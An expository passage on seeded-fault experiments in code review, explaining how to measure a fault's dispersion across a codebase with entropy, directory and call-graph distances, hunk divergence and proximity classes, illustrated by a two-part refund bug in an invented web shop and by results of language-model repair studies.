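# Controlling how widely a seeded fault is spread through a codebase

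## What the dispersion of a seeded fault is and why it is varied

A seeded fault is a defect that an experimenter plants in a program, knowing exactly where it is and what it does, to see whether someone else finds it. Software engineers adopted the technique in the 1970s, mainly to judge testing. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, lists the usual purposes: evaluating how thorough a set of tests is, choosing additional tests, or estimating how many real faults remain. The estimate assumes that testers catch real and planted faults at similar rates. The technique also works for code review, where a person or a language model reads source code and reports what looks wrong. If an experimenter plants twenty faults in isolated copies of some code and the reviewer reports fourteen of them, the detection rate is 70 percent.

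Dispersion is how widely a seeded fault is spread through the codebase. A wrong comparison sign on one line that has its consequence on the next line has almost no dispersion. A fault is more dispersed if it consists of several edits in distant files, or of one edit whose consequence appears far away in the code. Each contiguous edit in a fault is called a *part*. Dispersion can be measured by the number of places the parts occupy, by the distance between them, or by the path from the fault's *trigger* (the point where the input or state that sets it off enters the program) to its *effect* (the point where someone can observe the wrong behaviour).

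Spread matters because a large codebase is too large to read all at once. Reviewers divide it into *review units*, a practice called *decomposition*, and read one unit at a time, sometimes alongside summaries of the others. When a fault is spread across several units, a reviewer may find each unit acceptable even though the combination is wrong. Researchers vary dispersion to find the spread at which this starts to reduce detections.

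### A web shop that refunds too little

This example uses an invented web shop that reads orders from text files, stores them, and later pays refunds. The listing leaves out the import statements.

```python
# shop/intake/imports.py
def parse_amount(text):              # text is "USD 40" or just "40"
    dollars = int(text.replace("USD", ""))
    return dollars * 100, "cents"

# shop/store/orders.py
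orders = {}

def save_order(order_id, amount, unit):
    orders[order_id] = {"amount": amount, "unit": unit}

def load_order(order_id):
    return orders[order_id]

# shop/money/billing.py
def order_total(order_id):           # result in cents
    order = load_order(order_id)
    if order["unit"] == "whole dollars":
        return order["amount"] * 100
    return order["amount"]

# shop/money/refunds.py
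payouts = []                         # the bank reads these as cents

def issue_refund(order_id):
    payouts.append((order_id, order_total(order_id)))

# shop/jobs.py
def run_import(rows):
    for order_id, text in rows:
        amount, unit = parse_amount(text)
        save_order(order_id, amount, unit)

def run_refunds(order_ids):
    for order_id in order_ids:
        issue_refund(order_id)

def main(rows, order_ids):
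    run_import(rows)
    run_refunds(order_ids)
```

This version is correct. `parse_amount` turns every amount into cents, so no record is ever marked "whole dollars", and the safeguard conversion in `order_total` never runs.

The seeded fault has two parts. Part 1 adds two lines to `parse_amount`, just before its final `return`, so that an amount without a currency code stays in dollars and gets a mark that records this:

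```python
    if not text.startswith("USD"):
        return dollars, "whole dollars"
```

Part 2 deletes the two lines in `order_total` that convert such records. For an order that arrives as plain "40", the four possible versions of the shop behave like this:

| Version | Stored record | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 4000, cents | $40.00 |
| Part 1 only | 40, whole dollars | $40.00 |
| Part 2 only | 4000, cents | $40.00 |
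| Both parts | 40, whole dollars | $0.40 |

Either part alone is harmless to the shop as a whole, provided the store contains no older records in dollars. Together, they make the refund a hundredth of the right sum. With only part 2 in place, a test that passed `order_total` an invented record in whole dollars would fail, even though the shop would still pay correctly.

Two diagrams help describe where the fault lies. The first, a *call graph*, has one node per function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. In the shop, `main` points to `run_import` and `run_refunds`; `run_import` points to `parse_amount` and `save_order`; and a chain of arrows leads from `run_refunds` through `issue_refund` and `order_total` to `load_order`. No arrow or chain of arrows leads from `parse_amount` to `order_total`, and the two functions affect each other only through the stored record.

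A *dependency path* describes that link. A statement has a data dependence on another if it uses a value the other produced, and a control dependence if the other's outcome (that of an `if` test, for example) decides whether it runs. An amount without a currency code triggers the refund fault in `parse_amount`. The number then passes through `run_import` into `save_order`, stays in the record until `load_order` fetches it, and passes through `order_total` to `issue_refund`, where the effect appears as a wrong payout. A *boundary crossing* is a step on this path whose two ends lie in different review units.

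Suppose that one reviewer gets the directory `shop/intake` and another gets `shop/money`. The first sees a function that returns a number with an accurate description of its unit, which is a reasonable design. The second sees `order_total` return the stored amount as cents, with no sign that a record could hold anything else. (If the second reviewer reads a list of changes instead of the finished code, the deleted conversion is a visible clue.) A careful reader of `shop/money` can report only that the refund is right if every record is in cents. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) likewise calls the vulnerabilities it finds in single functions of real code "potential", because whether they are real depends on the surrounding context.

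### How much a single unit leaves out

Most of the evidence on this comes from security research on single functions, about the smallest unit anyone would review. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88 percent of them posed the task as a yes-or-no question about one function. They then studied functions from the most popular datasets, and more than 90 percent could not be judged vulnerable or safe without context from outside the function. One of their examples divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but the function's text doesn't show whether every caller already checks for that.

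Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring the structure of the code, and it did about as well as the state of the art. This suggests that detectors score well on these datasets because of accidental regularities in the data, so their high scores are weak evidence that the functions contain enough information for detection.

A more recent count is somewhat lower. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the bodies of 138 functions with confirmed vulnerabilities were each enough for a correct verdict. For 99 of them (71.7 percent), the body was not enough. The missing evidence was most often inside a function that the suspect one calls (60 percent of those cases), followed by checks made by a caller (19 percent), type definitions or global constants (13 percent), and earlier steps of the data flow (8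 percent). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues looked only at vulnerable functions while Risse and colleagues included safe ones, and a figure based on a model's judgement is rough. Still, in both counts well over half of the functions needed outside evidence. The figures don't establish how the loss changes when the units are larger than a function, or when the fault is more or less spread out.

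Showing the reviewer more code may not help. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), which studied fixing bugs rather than finding them, reports that broader context helped language models with bugs that depended on several files but hurt them when the fix was local. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise found that naively adding context does not overcome the limits of judging functions alone. For a compact fault, reviewing the whole codebase may therefore work no better than reviewing it in pieces, and possibly worse. An experiment with one fault at one level of spread could favor either method.

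Experimenters vary dispersion to measure how it affects detection. They build a *fault family*, a set of versions of one fault with the same behaviour and different dispersion, and give the versions to reviewers. The share of faults found, plotted against dispersion, is the *detection curve*. A widely spread fault may be hard to find even for a reviewer with the whole codebase, so experimenters need a second curve, from whole-codebase review, to measure how much the division into units reduces detection. The difference between the two curves at the same dispersion is the *decomposition gap*. Experimenters also need *clean twins*, versions with edits of the same size and layout but no fault, because a reviewer who objected to every edit would otherwise get a perfect score.

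### Delocalized plans

The suspicion that scattered code misleads readers goes back to research on how programmers understand programs. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) used "plan" to mean a technique for carrying out a programmer's intention, such as setting a total to zero and then adding each new number to it in a loop. A plan is delocalized when its lines are in different parts of the program. Their central claim was that readers are less likely to recognise a plan correctly when its lines are further apart.

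They videotaped six professional programmers who thought aloud while adding a feature to a Fortran program that managed a small database of personnel records. The program had 15 routines and about 300 lines, and the new feature was to restore a record that the user had deleted. One programmer used the deletion routine as a template and found a line that added one to a counter. The documentation described the counter as the number of changes in the session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and copied the line. The program used the counter only at the end of a session, to decide whether it had to write the database out again. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the counter should have gone down, and his version wrote out the database more often than necessary. The line that showed how the counter was used was in the main routine, which he was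 not looking at.

Another of their examples resembles the web shop. The Fortran program guarded against an overfull array in two places, once when it created a record and once when it read the database from disk. The first check kept the database from growing too large, so the second was redundant, but neither the original author nor any of the readers noticed. The conversion in `order_total` is redundant in the same way. Deleting it has no effect until a colleague changes `parse_amount`.

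Letovsky and Soloway explained these failures by the effort needed to avoid them. A reader could suspend judgement about a puzzling line or look for its counterpart, but in practice programmers prefer to guess from nearby code, particularly when the guess is plausible and checking it looks like a lot of work. This explanation is a convincing account of how a reviewer might pass part 1 of the refund fault, but the study is weak evidence about the effect of distance. It had six subjects and one program, and it did not compare compact and scattered versions of the same plan, which is the comparison a fault family provides. Controlled experiments on how well people find delocalized defects came later.

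Two of their suggestions still matter for the design of such experiments. They suggested defining delocalized plans by data flow links between widely separated parts of the code, which is closer to the dependency path than to a line count. They also wanted documentation to state what a variable is for as well as what it contains, and Soloway, Pinto and colleagues (1988) pursued that remedy in *Designing Documentation to Compensate for Delocalized Plans*. Giving a reviewer who sees only one unit a summary of the others follows the same idea. Such help is still needed because, according to *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, many plans in long object-oriented programs are delocalized, since one plan can use many objects and one object can serve many plans.

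### Spread is not size, subtlety or number

If the more dispersed versions of a fault are also bigger, or harder to notice for some other reason, a fall in detection as dispersion rises shows little about the effect of dispersion. *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) supplies most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these properties. It defines a fault as the difference between an incorrect program and some correct one, and notes that a fault may be in one statement or "textually dispersed" over several. Its syntactic size is the smallest number of statements or tokens that one must change to get a correct program. Its semantic size is the share of possible inputs for which the program gives a wrong result.

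The refund fault complicates the first definition. The experimenter changed four lines, adding two and deleting two. But undoing either part alone restores correct refunds, so Offutt and Hayes's count includes only one part. Anyone comparing the sizes of two versions has to use the same count for both.

The size of a fault also affects how hard it is to find, independently of its spread. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested how well models identify the faulty lines in a file, and difficulty generally rose with the number of such lines. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the share of cases solved in at least one of ten attempts stayed below 10% for files with three or more faulty lines. If an experimenter spreads a fault by adding lines to it, detection may therefore drop even if the spread itself has no effect. A fault can also be large without being spread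 out, as when a long function is wrong from top to bottom. A small fault can have wide effects, such as a change to one import statement in *RepoDebug* (2025), a collection of planted bugs, that has consequences in several files.

Most of those one-line bugs are not subtle, since only about 5 percent of the bugs in the collection compile without an immediate failure. Subtlety is separate from dispersion, and semantic size is a fair measure of how subtle a fault is to tests. Offutt and Hayes contrast a loop that subtracts where it should add, a tiny change in text that makes every result wrong, with a program that computes the mean instead of the median, a large change in text that still gives the right answer for many lists. An experimenter can estimate semantic size by running many inputs and counting how many expose the fault. If one imported amount in twenty lacks a currency code, and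 customers return all kinds of orders equally often, one refund in twenty will be wrong. A different condition in part 1 would change that share without moving a line. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, which compared four tools for planting faults, concluded that similarity in text does not reflect similarity in behaviour, so an experimenter has to measure subtlety directly. For a human or machine reader, subtlety depends on more than semantic size, because a telling variable name or a comment can reveal even a fault that rarely affects the output.

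Parts can also change each other's subtlety. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, called mutants, and counts how many cause a test to fail. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) describes a pair of changes that two tests each detect separately, while only one test detects the combination. The refund fault shows the opposite effect, because each part alone has a semantic size of zero in the running shop but the pair has a semantic size above zero.

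Such pairs seldom arise by chance. Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016), in *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, combined mutants at random in 17 Java projects. Only 13 of the 10,153 pairs made a test fail when each change alone had passed. Both changes were always in the same class, so the count doesn't cover faults spread across different files. Changes that passed alone may also have been harmful, since the projects' test suites failed to detect between 5 and 54 percent of single mutants. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter who wants a fault of this kind has to design it.

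Dispersion is also different from the number of unrelated faults. Three independent mistakes in three directories, each with its own wrong behaviour, are three faults rather than one dispersed fault. Counting them as one would make detection appear to rise with dispersion, because each additional fault gives a reviewer another chance to find something wrong. If a reviewer finds each of *n* unrelated faults independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, that is 30 percent for one fault and about 66 percent for three. Parsai and colleagues used the same formula for tests and mutants, and their measurements for pairs followed it almost exactly. In the refund fault, neither place is wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to connect the two to notice the problem.

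## Counting the places a fault occupies

The easiest measures of dispersion to compute come from the *diff*, the list of lines that differ between the correct program and the faulty one. An experimenter can use it to count the parts of a fault, the functions and files that contain them, and the packages that contain the files (in Python and Java, a package corresponds to a directory). For the refund fault, each of these counts is two, since part 1 is in `parse_amount` in `shop/intake` and part 2 is in `order_total` in `shop/money`.

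Fixes for real bugs can have a similar number of parts but be spread across very different numbers of files. Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, counted the places that developers edited to fix the Java bugs in Defects4J. One fix in the Mockito project had 20 parts, all in one file. Another, in JacksonDatabind, had 26 parts in 16 files, because it changed exception handling throughout the project.

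Even the number of parts, which programmers call *hunks*, depends on how a diff tool groups changed lines. By default, Git, the most common such tool, prints three unchanged lines on each side of a change and merges two changes into one hunk if six or fewer unchanged lines separate them. To count contiguous edits, an experimenter has to generate the diff without these surrounding lines.

### Entropy of the edited lines

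A fault with nine edited lines in one file and one in another touches as many files as a fault with five in each, though most of the first fault is in one place. Entropy captures the difference. If *pᵢ* is the share of the edited lines that lie in file *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The entropy is zero when all the lines are in one file and reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, when *k* files have equal shares. Six lines in one file and two in another give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. The refund fault, with two lines in each of two files, has an entropy of 1 bit. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of evenly edited files, about 1.75 for the six-and-two split.

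The measure comes from bug prediction, which tries to forecast which files will contain bugs. *A Developer Centered Bug Prediction Model*, by Di Nucci, Palomba and colleagues, credits Hassan with using the entropy of changes to describe how scattered a project's changes are over a period. When applied to a single fault, entropy can change even if the fault stays in the same places. If an experimenter pads part 1 of the refund fault from two lines to six, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81. Entropy also doesn't account for distance, so two neighbouring files give the same result as two files at opposite ends of the repository.

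### Distance between directories and packages

File paths give a rough idea of distance at almost no cost. Nashid and colleagues write each path as a sequence of directories, count how many directories two paths share from the start, and divide by the length of the longer path:

*F* = 1 − (shared directories) / (directories in the longer path)

The two parts of the refund fault are in `shop/intake` and `shop/money`, which share one directory out of two, so *F* = 0.5. *F* is 0 whether two parts are in the same file or in different files of the same directory, so a report of *F* should include the number of files.

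The value of this distance depends on path depth. Nashid and colleagues describe the distance as independent of depth, but that is true only of its range, which is always 0 to 1. If a programmer moved the whole shop into a folder `org/example`, the two paths would share three directories out of four and *F* would drop to 0.25, with no change to the code. Java projects usually have long common prefixes like this. The median *F* for Defects4J fixes that span several files is also 0.25, but the same value in a shallow Python project would mean something different.

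A count of steps in the package tree avoids this problem. Di Nucci and colleagues use such a count in *structural scattering*, which they designed to measure how scattered a developer's work is. They take all the classes that a developer changed in a period, find the distance between every pair (the number of packages one has to pass through to get from one class to the other), and compute

structural scattering = (number of classes) × (mean distance over all pairs)

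Their example is a developer of Apache Ant, a tool for building software, who changed four classes in two months. Two of the classes were in the package `taskdefs`, one was in the package above it, and one was in `types.mappers`. The six distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, with a mean of 1.67, so the score is 6.67. Without the class in `types.mappers`, it would be 2. *On the Role of Developer’s Scattered Changes in Bug Prediction*, an earlier paper by Di Nucci, Palomba and colleagues, gives 3.00 for the same three classes, apparently by mistake, since its formula also gives 2.

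The formula also works for a seeded fault if the classes are replaced with the files that contain the fault's parts. If one file is in `shop/intake` and another is in `shop/money`, the path between them goes up one level and down one, so the distance is 2 and the score is 2 files × 2 = 4. A common prefix such as `org/example` does not change the distance. But four files with a mean distance of 1 also score 4, and ten files in the same package score zero, so reporting the number of files and the mean distance separately is more informative than reporting their product.

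Di Nucci and colleagues chose the mean over the median so that one distant class would affect the score. But the two averages are equal in the example they use to justify the choice, which has three files in one package and a fourth elsewhere. Three of the six pairwise distances are zero and the other three are equal, so the mean and median are both half the nonzero distance. With four files together and a fifth elsewhere, six of the ten distances are zero, so the median is zero while the mean is still above zero.

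Classes in the same package may also have little in common, so Di Nucci and colleagues added *semantic scattering*, which divides the number of classes by the mean similarity of their text. Three Ant classes in a single package had a structural scattering of zero and a semantic scattering of 24.32. Across 26 Apache projects, a bug prediction model built on the two scores outperformed one built on change entropy by an average of 10.3 percent in F-measure, a combined score for false alarms and misses. This is evidence that scattered work tends to produce bugs, but their data don't show whether a scattered bug is harder to find.

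### Hunk divergence

Nashid and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a single score, *hunk divergence*. For each pair of parts it uses three distances between 0 and 1:

- *L*, the lexical distance, is 1 minus the BLEU score of the two edits. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words or symbols that two texts share.
- *A* is the distance in the *abstract syntax tree* (AST), the tree of nested statements and expressions that a parser builds from a file. For two parts in the same file, *A* = ln(1 + *d*) / ln(1 + *D*), where *d* is the number of steps between the parts in the tree and *D* is the longest such distance in the file. For parts in different files, *A* = 1.
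- *F* is the directory distance defined above.

With a weight *γ* that increases the influence of the directory distance, the score for a pair is

pair score = *L* × (*A* + *γF*) / (1 + *γ*)

and the score for a fault with *n* parts is

hunk divergence = ln(*n*) × (mean pair score)

The logarithm makes the score rise with the number of parts, but ever more slowly. Five parts that differ as much as possible score ln 5, or about 1.61.

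The two edits in the refund fault share few symbols, so we assume a lexical distance of 0.9. The edits are in different files, so *A* = 1, and *F* = 0.5. With the paper's weight of 2, the pair score is 0.9 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.6, and the hunk divergence is 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. If both edits were in one file with an AST distance of 0.6, the pair score would be 0.9 × 0.6 / 3 = 0.18 and the hunk divergence about 0.12.

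The formula has a serious flaw as a measure of dispersion. It multiplies everything else by the lexical distance, so if an experimenter makes the same one-line edit in ten distant files, *L* is zero for every pair and the hunk divergence is zero. Rewording one part of a fault can also change the score, even though every edit stays in the same place. The problem is less visible in natural bugs, where edits usually differ (the median lexical distance in the Defects4J fixes is 0.94), but it would affect an experimenter who builds a fault from repeated edits. The first three layouts in the table are versions of the refund fault, and the fourth is an identical edit in ten packages directly under `shop`.

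| Layout | Parts | Files | Entropy (bits) | Mean *F* | Structural scattering | Hunk divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Two files, one package | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Two packages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Ten packages, identical edits | 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

It is also not entirely clear how to reproduce the published scores. Two parts in the same file have *F* = 0, so with a weight of 2 their pair score can't exceed 1/3 and their hunk divergence can't exceed 0.23. Yet *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, lists a JacksonDatabind bug with two parts in one file and a divergence of 0.588. The group calls the weight "context-sensitive", and a value near zero for parts in the same file would explain the figure. With that value, the one-file version of the refund fault would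 score about 0.37, only slightly less than the 0.42 of the version in two packages. Bugs spread over several functions of one file have a mean divergence of 0.14 in Python and 0.43 in Java, but the group wrote a separate program for Python bugs, so some of that gap may come from the programs rather than the bugs.

An experimenter measuring dispersion should therefore report the directory distance *F* separately, next to the numbers of parts and files, and treat hunk divergence as describing how varied the edits are. None of these measures takes into account what the code does. They would be the same if the two functions in the refund fault were unrelated, so the experimenter should also measure distances along calls and dependencies.

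### Five classes of spread

Nashid and colleagues also sort fixes into five *proximity classes* by location alone, so the wording of the edits plays no role. In order of increasing spread, they are:

- **Nucleus:** all parts are in one method.
- **Cluster:** the parts are in one file but not all in one method.
- **Orbit:** the parts are in several files of one package.
- **Sprawl:** the parts are in several packages, and every pair of packages shares more than three directory levels.
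- **Fragment:** the parts are in several packages, and at least one pair shares three levels or fewer.

The threshold of three is half the median package depth in their data, so it suits Java projects with deep directory trees. The refund fault falls into Fragment because its packages share only one level. In a shop codebase two levels deep, any fault spanning two packages would be classed as Fragment, even if the threshold were halved to match the shop's depth. The class also depends only on the most distant pair, so a fix with two parts can be in Fragment while the JacksonDatabind fix, with 26 parts in 16 files, is in Sprawl.

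### How widely natural fixes spread

Of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, 372 (44.6 percent) have fixes with several parts, a subset that Nashid and colleagues call Hunk4J. In Hunk4J, 244 fixes have all their parts in one file, and the other 128, about 15 percent of all Defects4J bugs, span several files. The median fix in Hunk4J has three parts in one file. The maximum is 47 parts for one bug and 16 files for another.

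Fixes that span more files also tend to have more parts. Of the fixes that span several files, 53 percent have four or more parts, compared with 20 percent of those within one file. Comparing natural bugs by number of files therefore also compares them by number of parts.

The share of fixes with several parts is about the same in Python. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects, 220 fixes (44 percent) have more than one part. Many of those issues are feature requests. Nashid and colleagues kept only the 32 that carried a bug label, and 22 of these have fixes within one file.

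Fixes appear more scattered in a broader survey, *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018), which searched the histories of 100 GitHub projects for commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages contained words such as "bug" and "fix". Most of these commits touched several files, though typically fewer than ten. These figures probably overstate how widely the bugs themselves spread, because the survey counted documentation and build scripts as well as source code, and a commit may contain unrelated changes or adjustments to code that only uses the repaired function.

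Walkinshaw and Minku also found that the 20 percent of files with the most fixes were involved in about 80 percent of fixes. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025) found known faults in only 16 to 17 percent of the modules of 16 projects. Both results concern the distribution of many faults over a codebase, not the spread of a single fault. A codebase can have all its faults in a few modules even if each fault has only one part.

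A more basic problem with using any of these figures as a guide to realistic seeds is that they describe fixes, and a fix can be much more compact than the fault. Undoing either part of the refund fault repairs it, so if it had arisen naturally, the project's history would show a one-part fix in one file, and the bug would not be among the 372. Faults that depend on two distant places may therefore be more common than the counts indicate. The same bug can also be fixed in different places. In an example from Nashid and colleagues, a programmer can prevent a crash on a missing value either in the function that receives the value or in the code that calls that function.

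### Repair success by class

Nashid and colleagues first tested how well language models repair the bugs in Hunk4J. Each model received the faulty code, the exact location of the bug, a description of the problem and the failing tests, and returned one patch. A repair counted as successful if the program compiled and passed all its tests. In a second condition, the prompt also contained similar past fixes, and the model could revise its patch after seeing compiler errors or test failures. The best model was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

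| Class | Bugs | Repaired by o4-mini alone | Repaired by o4-mini with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 59 | 49% | 64% |
| Cluster | 185 | 24% | 34% |
| Orbit | 67 | 24% | 28% |
| Sprawl | 50 | 22% | 22% |
| Fragment | 11 | 0% | 27% |

In the feedback condition, success drops by far the most between Nucleus, where the fault's parts are all in one method, and Cluster, where they are in several methods of the same file. It falls much less from Cluster to the wider classes. If spread is the cause, most of its effect appears before a second file is involved, and an experimenter who recorded only the number of files would miss it.

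Fragment has only 11 bugs, so its figures are too uncertain to support much. Each repair adds nine percentage points, and the 27 percent is three bugs. None of the five models compared repaired a Fragment bug unaided, which the authors treat as a hard limit of current models. But a model with o4-mini's 22 percent success rate in Sprawl would fail on all 11 bugs by chance about one time in fifteen, and the weaker models would do so more often.

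Hunk divergence was also higher for the bugs that models failed to repair. For o4-mini without feedback, the median was 0.50 for these bugs and 0.29 for the repaired ones. In a random pair of one repaired and one unrepaired bug, the unrepaired one scored higher roughly 77 percent of the time. The score combines the number of parts, their wording and their location, so this result cannot show which of them made the repairs difficult. The proximity classes have a similar problem, because they contain different bugs from different projects rather than versions of one bug.

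The later study tested *coding agents*, programs in which a language model searches a codebase, edits it and runs tests over many steps. Nashid and colleagues gave four agents the 372 Java bugs and the 32 Python bugs. The agents received a bug report and could run the failing tests, but had to find the bugs themselves. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, repaired 93 percent of the bugs, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5, repaired 87 percent.

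The results by class are less regular than the paper's conclusion that accuracy declines consistently as bugs become more dispersed. Claude Code repaired all the bugs in Nucleus, 93 percent in Cluster, 88 percent in Orbit, 92 percent in Sprawl and 87 percent in Fragment. Codex did better in Orbit and Sprawl (90 and 92 percent) than in Cluster (85 percent), and dropped to 73 percent only in Fragment, which has 15 bugs in this larger collection. All four agents failed on the same twelve bugs. Seven of these were in Cluster, and eight came from JacksonDatabind, which supplied only a tenth of the collection. The paper attributes the difficulty of that project to its complex type system, so the kind of code may have mattered more than the spread of the bugs.

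Repair differs from detection. The models and agents knew that a bug existed and had a failing test that exposed it, while a reviewer starts with neither. Someone who has seen the wrong refund of $0.40 can trace it back through the stored record to `parse_amount`, but a reviewer who has only the code must first suspect that a record could be in dollars.

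## Measuring the distance between a fault's parts and between trigger and effect

The distance between two directories does not depend on what the code in them does. To measure how far apart two parts of a fault are in the working program, an experimenter can count the calls that connect their functions or trace the data from statement to statement.

### Counting calls

The simplest measure of distance between two functions in a call graph is the *undirected distance*, the smallest number of arrows that connect them, ignoring their direction. The shortest route from `parse_amount` to `order_total` goes up through `run_import` to `main`, then down through `run_refunds` and `issue_refund`. This route has five arrows, so the undirected distance between the two parts of the refund fault is 5.

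The *directed distance* uses only routes that follow the arrows from caller to called function. It is 2 from `run_refunds` to `order_total`. It is undefined between `parse_amount` and `order_total` because neither function calls the other, even indirectly. The experimenter should record such a distance as missing rather than as an arbitrary large number, which would distort any average.

The *common-caller distance* is the smallest combined length of the directed routes from a single function to both parts. For the refund fault, that function is `main`, which is two calls above `parse_amount` and three above `order_total`, so the distance is again 5.

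Herzig and Zeller, in *Untangling Changes*, used a weighted version to separate commits that mix unrelated tasks. Each arrow in their graph has a length of 1 divided by the number of calls between the two functions, so more calls make two functions closer. Every pair in the shop has one call, so the distance stays at 5. If `run_refunds` called `issue_refund` in two places, it would be 4.5. They found that no single measure, including this distance, package distance and shared variables, was enough to tell which edits belonged together. A combination put 63 to 75 percent of edits in the right group on average.

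Functions that developers change together often do not call each other. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) examined 7,490 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from popular Python projects. In the median pull request, only 30 percent of the changed functions had a call link to another changed function. Linked functions can also be in different files. Across 15 pull requests that the team read closely, a reader needed to see 110 called functions to understand their callers, and 58 of these were in a different file from the caller. That share is a rough estimate, because one author made the judgements and the sample was skewed towards pull requests with many call links.

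### Three or more parts

With more than two parts, there is a distance for every pair, and the experimenter has to reduce them to one number. The largest distance and the mean are the obvious choices. A third choice is the number of arrows in the smallest subtree of the call graph that connects all the parts. Adding a third part to the refund fault shows how the three differ:

| Function with the third part | Largest distance | Mean distance | Connecting subtree |
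|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `issue_refund` | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| `save_order` | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| `load_order` | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The mean distance falls in every case because the new part is close to one of the old ones, even though the fault now occupies more places. The largest distance and the size of the connecting subtree never fall when a part is added. But the largest distance depends on only two parts. Ten functions with the same caller are at most 2 apart, while ten functions in a chain of calls are up to 9 apart. The connecting subtree has 10 arrows in the first layout and 9 in the second, so by that measure the two are about equally spread.

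The subtree is the best single measure of how much of the program connects the fault's parts, but it tends to grow with the number of parts. An experimenter who wants to vary distance alone has to keep that number fixed.

### Functions that everything calls

Suppose a programmer adds a function `log`, which writes messages to a file, and calls it from both `parse_amount` and `order_total`. The undirected distance between those two callers drops from 5 to 2. The fault has not changed, and a reviewer who reads `log` learns nothing about refunds. Most large programs have such *hubs*, functions with very many callers, and these hubs can make nearly everything look close together.

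The common-caller distance remains 5, because `log` doesn't call either function. But this distance is too short when the hub is a caller. If one central function directly calls the code for every page of a website, all those pages are 2 apart. Herzig and Zeller's weighting makes the logging problem worse. If `parse_amount` and `order_total` each call `log` in four places, each arrow has length 1/4 and the distance between the parts is only 0.5.

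One remedy is to exclude hubs, by name (logging, settings, usage statistics) or by setting a limit on the number of callers. Doing so can also remove a real link. If a fault passes through a shared conversion function, the experimenter should keep that function even if it has many callers. Excluding `main` from the shop would leave no route between the two parts.

A gentler remedy is to make arrows into popular functions longer. For example, an arrow into a function with *c* callers could have the length

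1 + log₂ *c*

If all eight functions in the shop call `log`, each arrow into it has length 4. The route through `log` then has length 8, and the route through `main` is again the shortest, at 5. If only the two faulty functions call `log`, the route through it has length 4 and remains the shortest. This is generally reasonable, because a function with only two callers is more likely to be a meaningful link between them, but it is wrong for a logging function.

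Experimenters can also estimate the weights from data. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) uses past changes and their effects to learn a weight for each edge, from 0 if errors never cross it to 1 if they always do. If each edge's length is −log(weight), the shortest route is the one an error is most likely to follow, provided that it crosses each edge independently of the others. Whichever remedy experimenters choose, they should set the rule before they see any review results.

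### Calls that a static graph misses

A *static* call graph comes from reading the source code without running it. Several kinds of call are hard to recognise this way:

- **Callbacks:** one function passes another as a value, and some other code calls it later.
- **Dynamic dispatch:** a call such as `account.close()` runs different code depending on the type of `account`.
- **Framework routing:** a web framework calls a function when a certain address is requested, because a settings file pairs the two.

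If a framework started the shop's imports and refunds separately, there would be no `main`, and the distance between the two parts would change from 5 to missing.

Static call graphs often miss calls that happen at run time. In *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), one static tool missed 15,060 edges that appeared when the benchmark programs ran. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) notes that current analysers overlook many methods that Android apps call.

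More elaborate call graphs miss fewer real links but contain more false ones. *A Large Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) planted about 17,000 small faults in ten Java projects and used four kinds of call graph to predict which tests would fail. A prediction counted as complete if it included every failing test. Adding links for dynamic dispatch raised the share of complete predictions by about 15 percentage points on average, and adding shared fields raised it by another 5. The richer graphs also predicted many failures that didn't happen. In Gson, a library for reading and writing JSON data, the links for dynamic dispatch raised complete predictions for one type of fault from 36 to 93 percent but cut precision from 0.43 to 0.17. An added link can shorten the shortest route between two functions but can't lengthen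 it, so distances from different graph-building tools are not comparable.

The alternative is to run the program and record its calls. According to *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019), this never produces impossible edges and handles every language feature, but it misses any call the tests don't reach.

### Following the data

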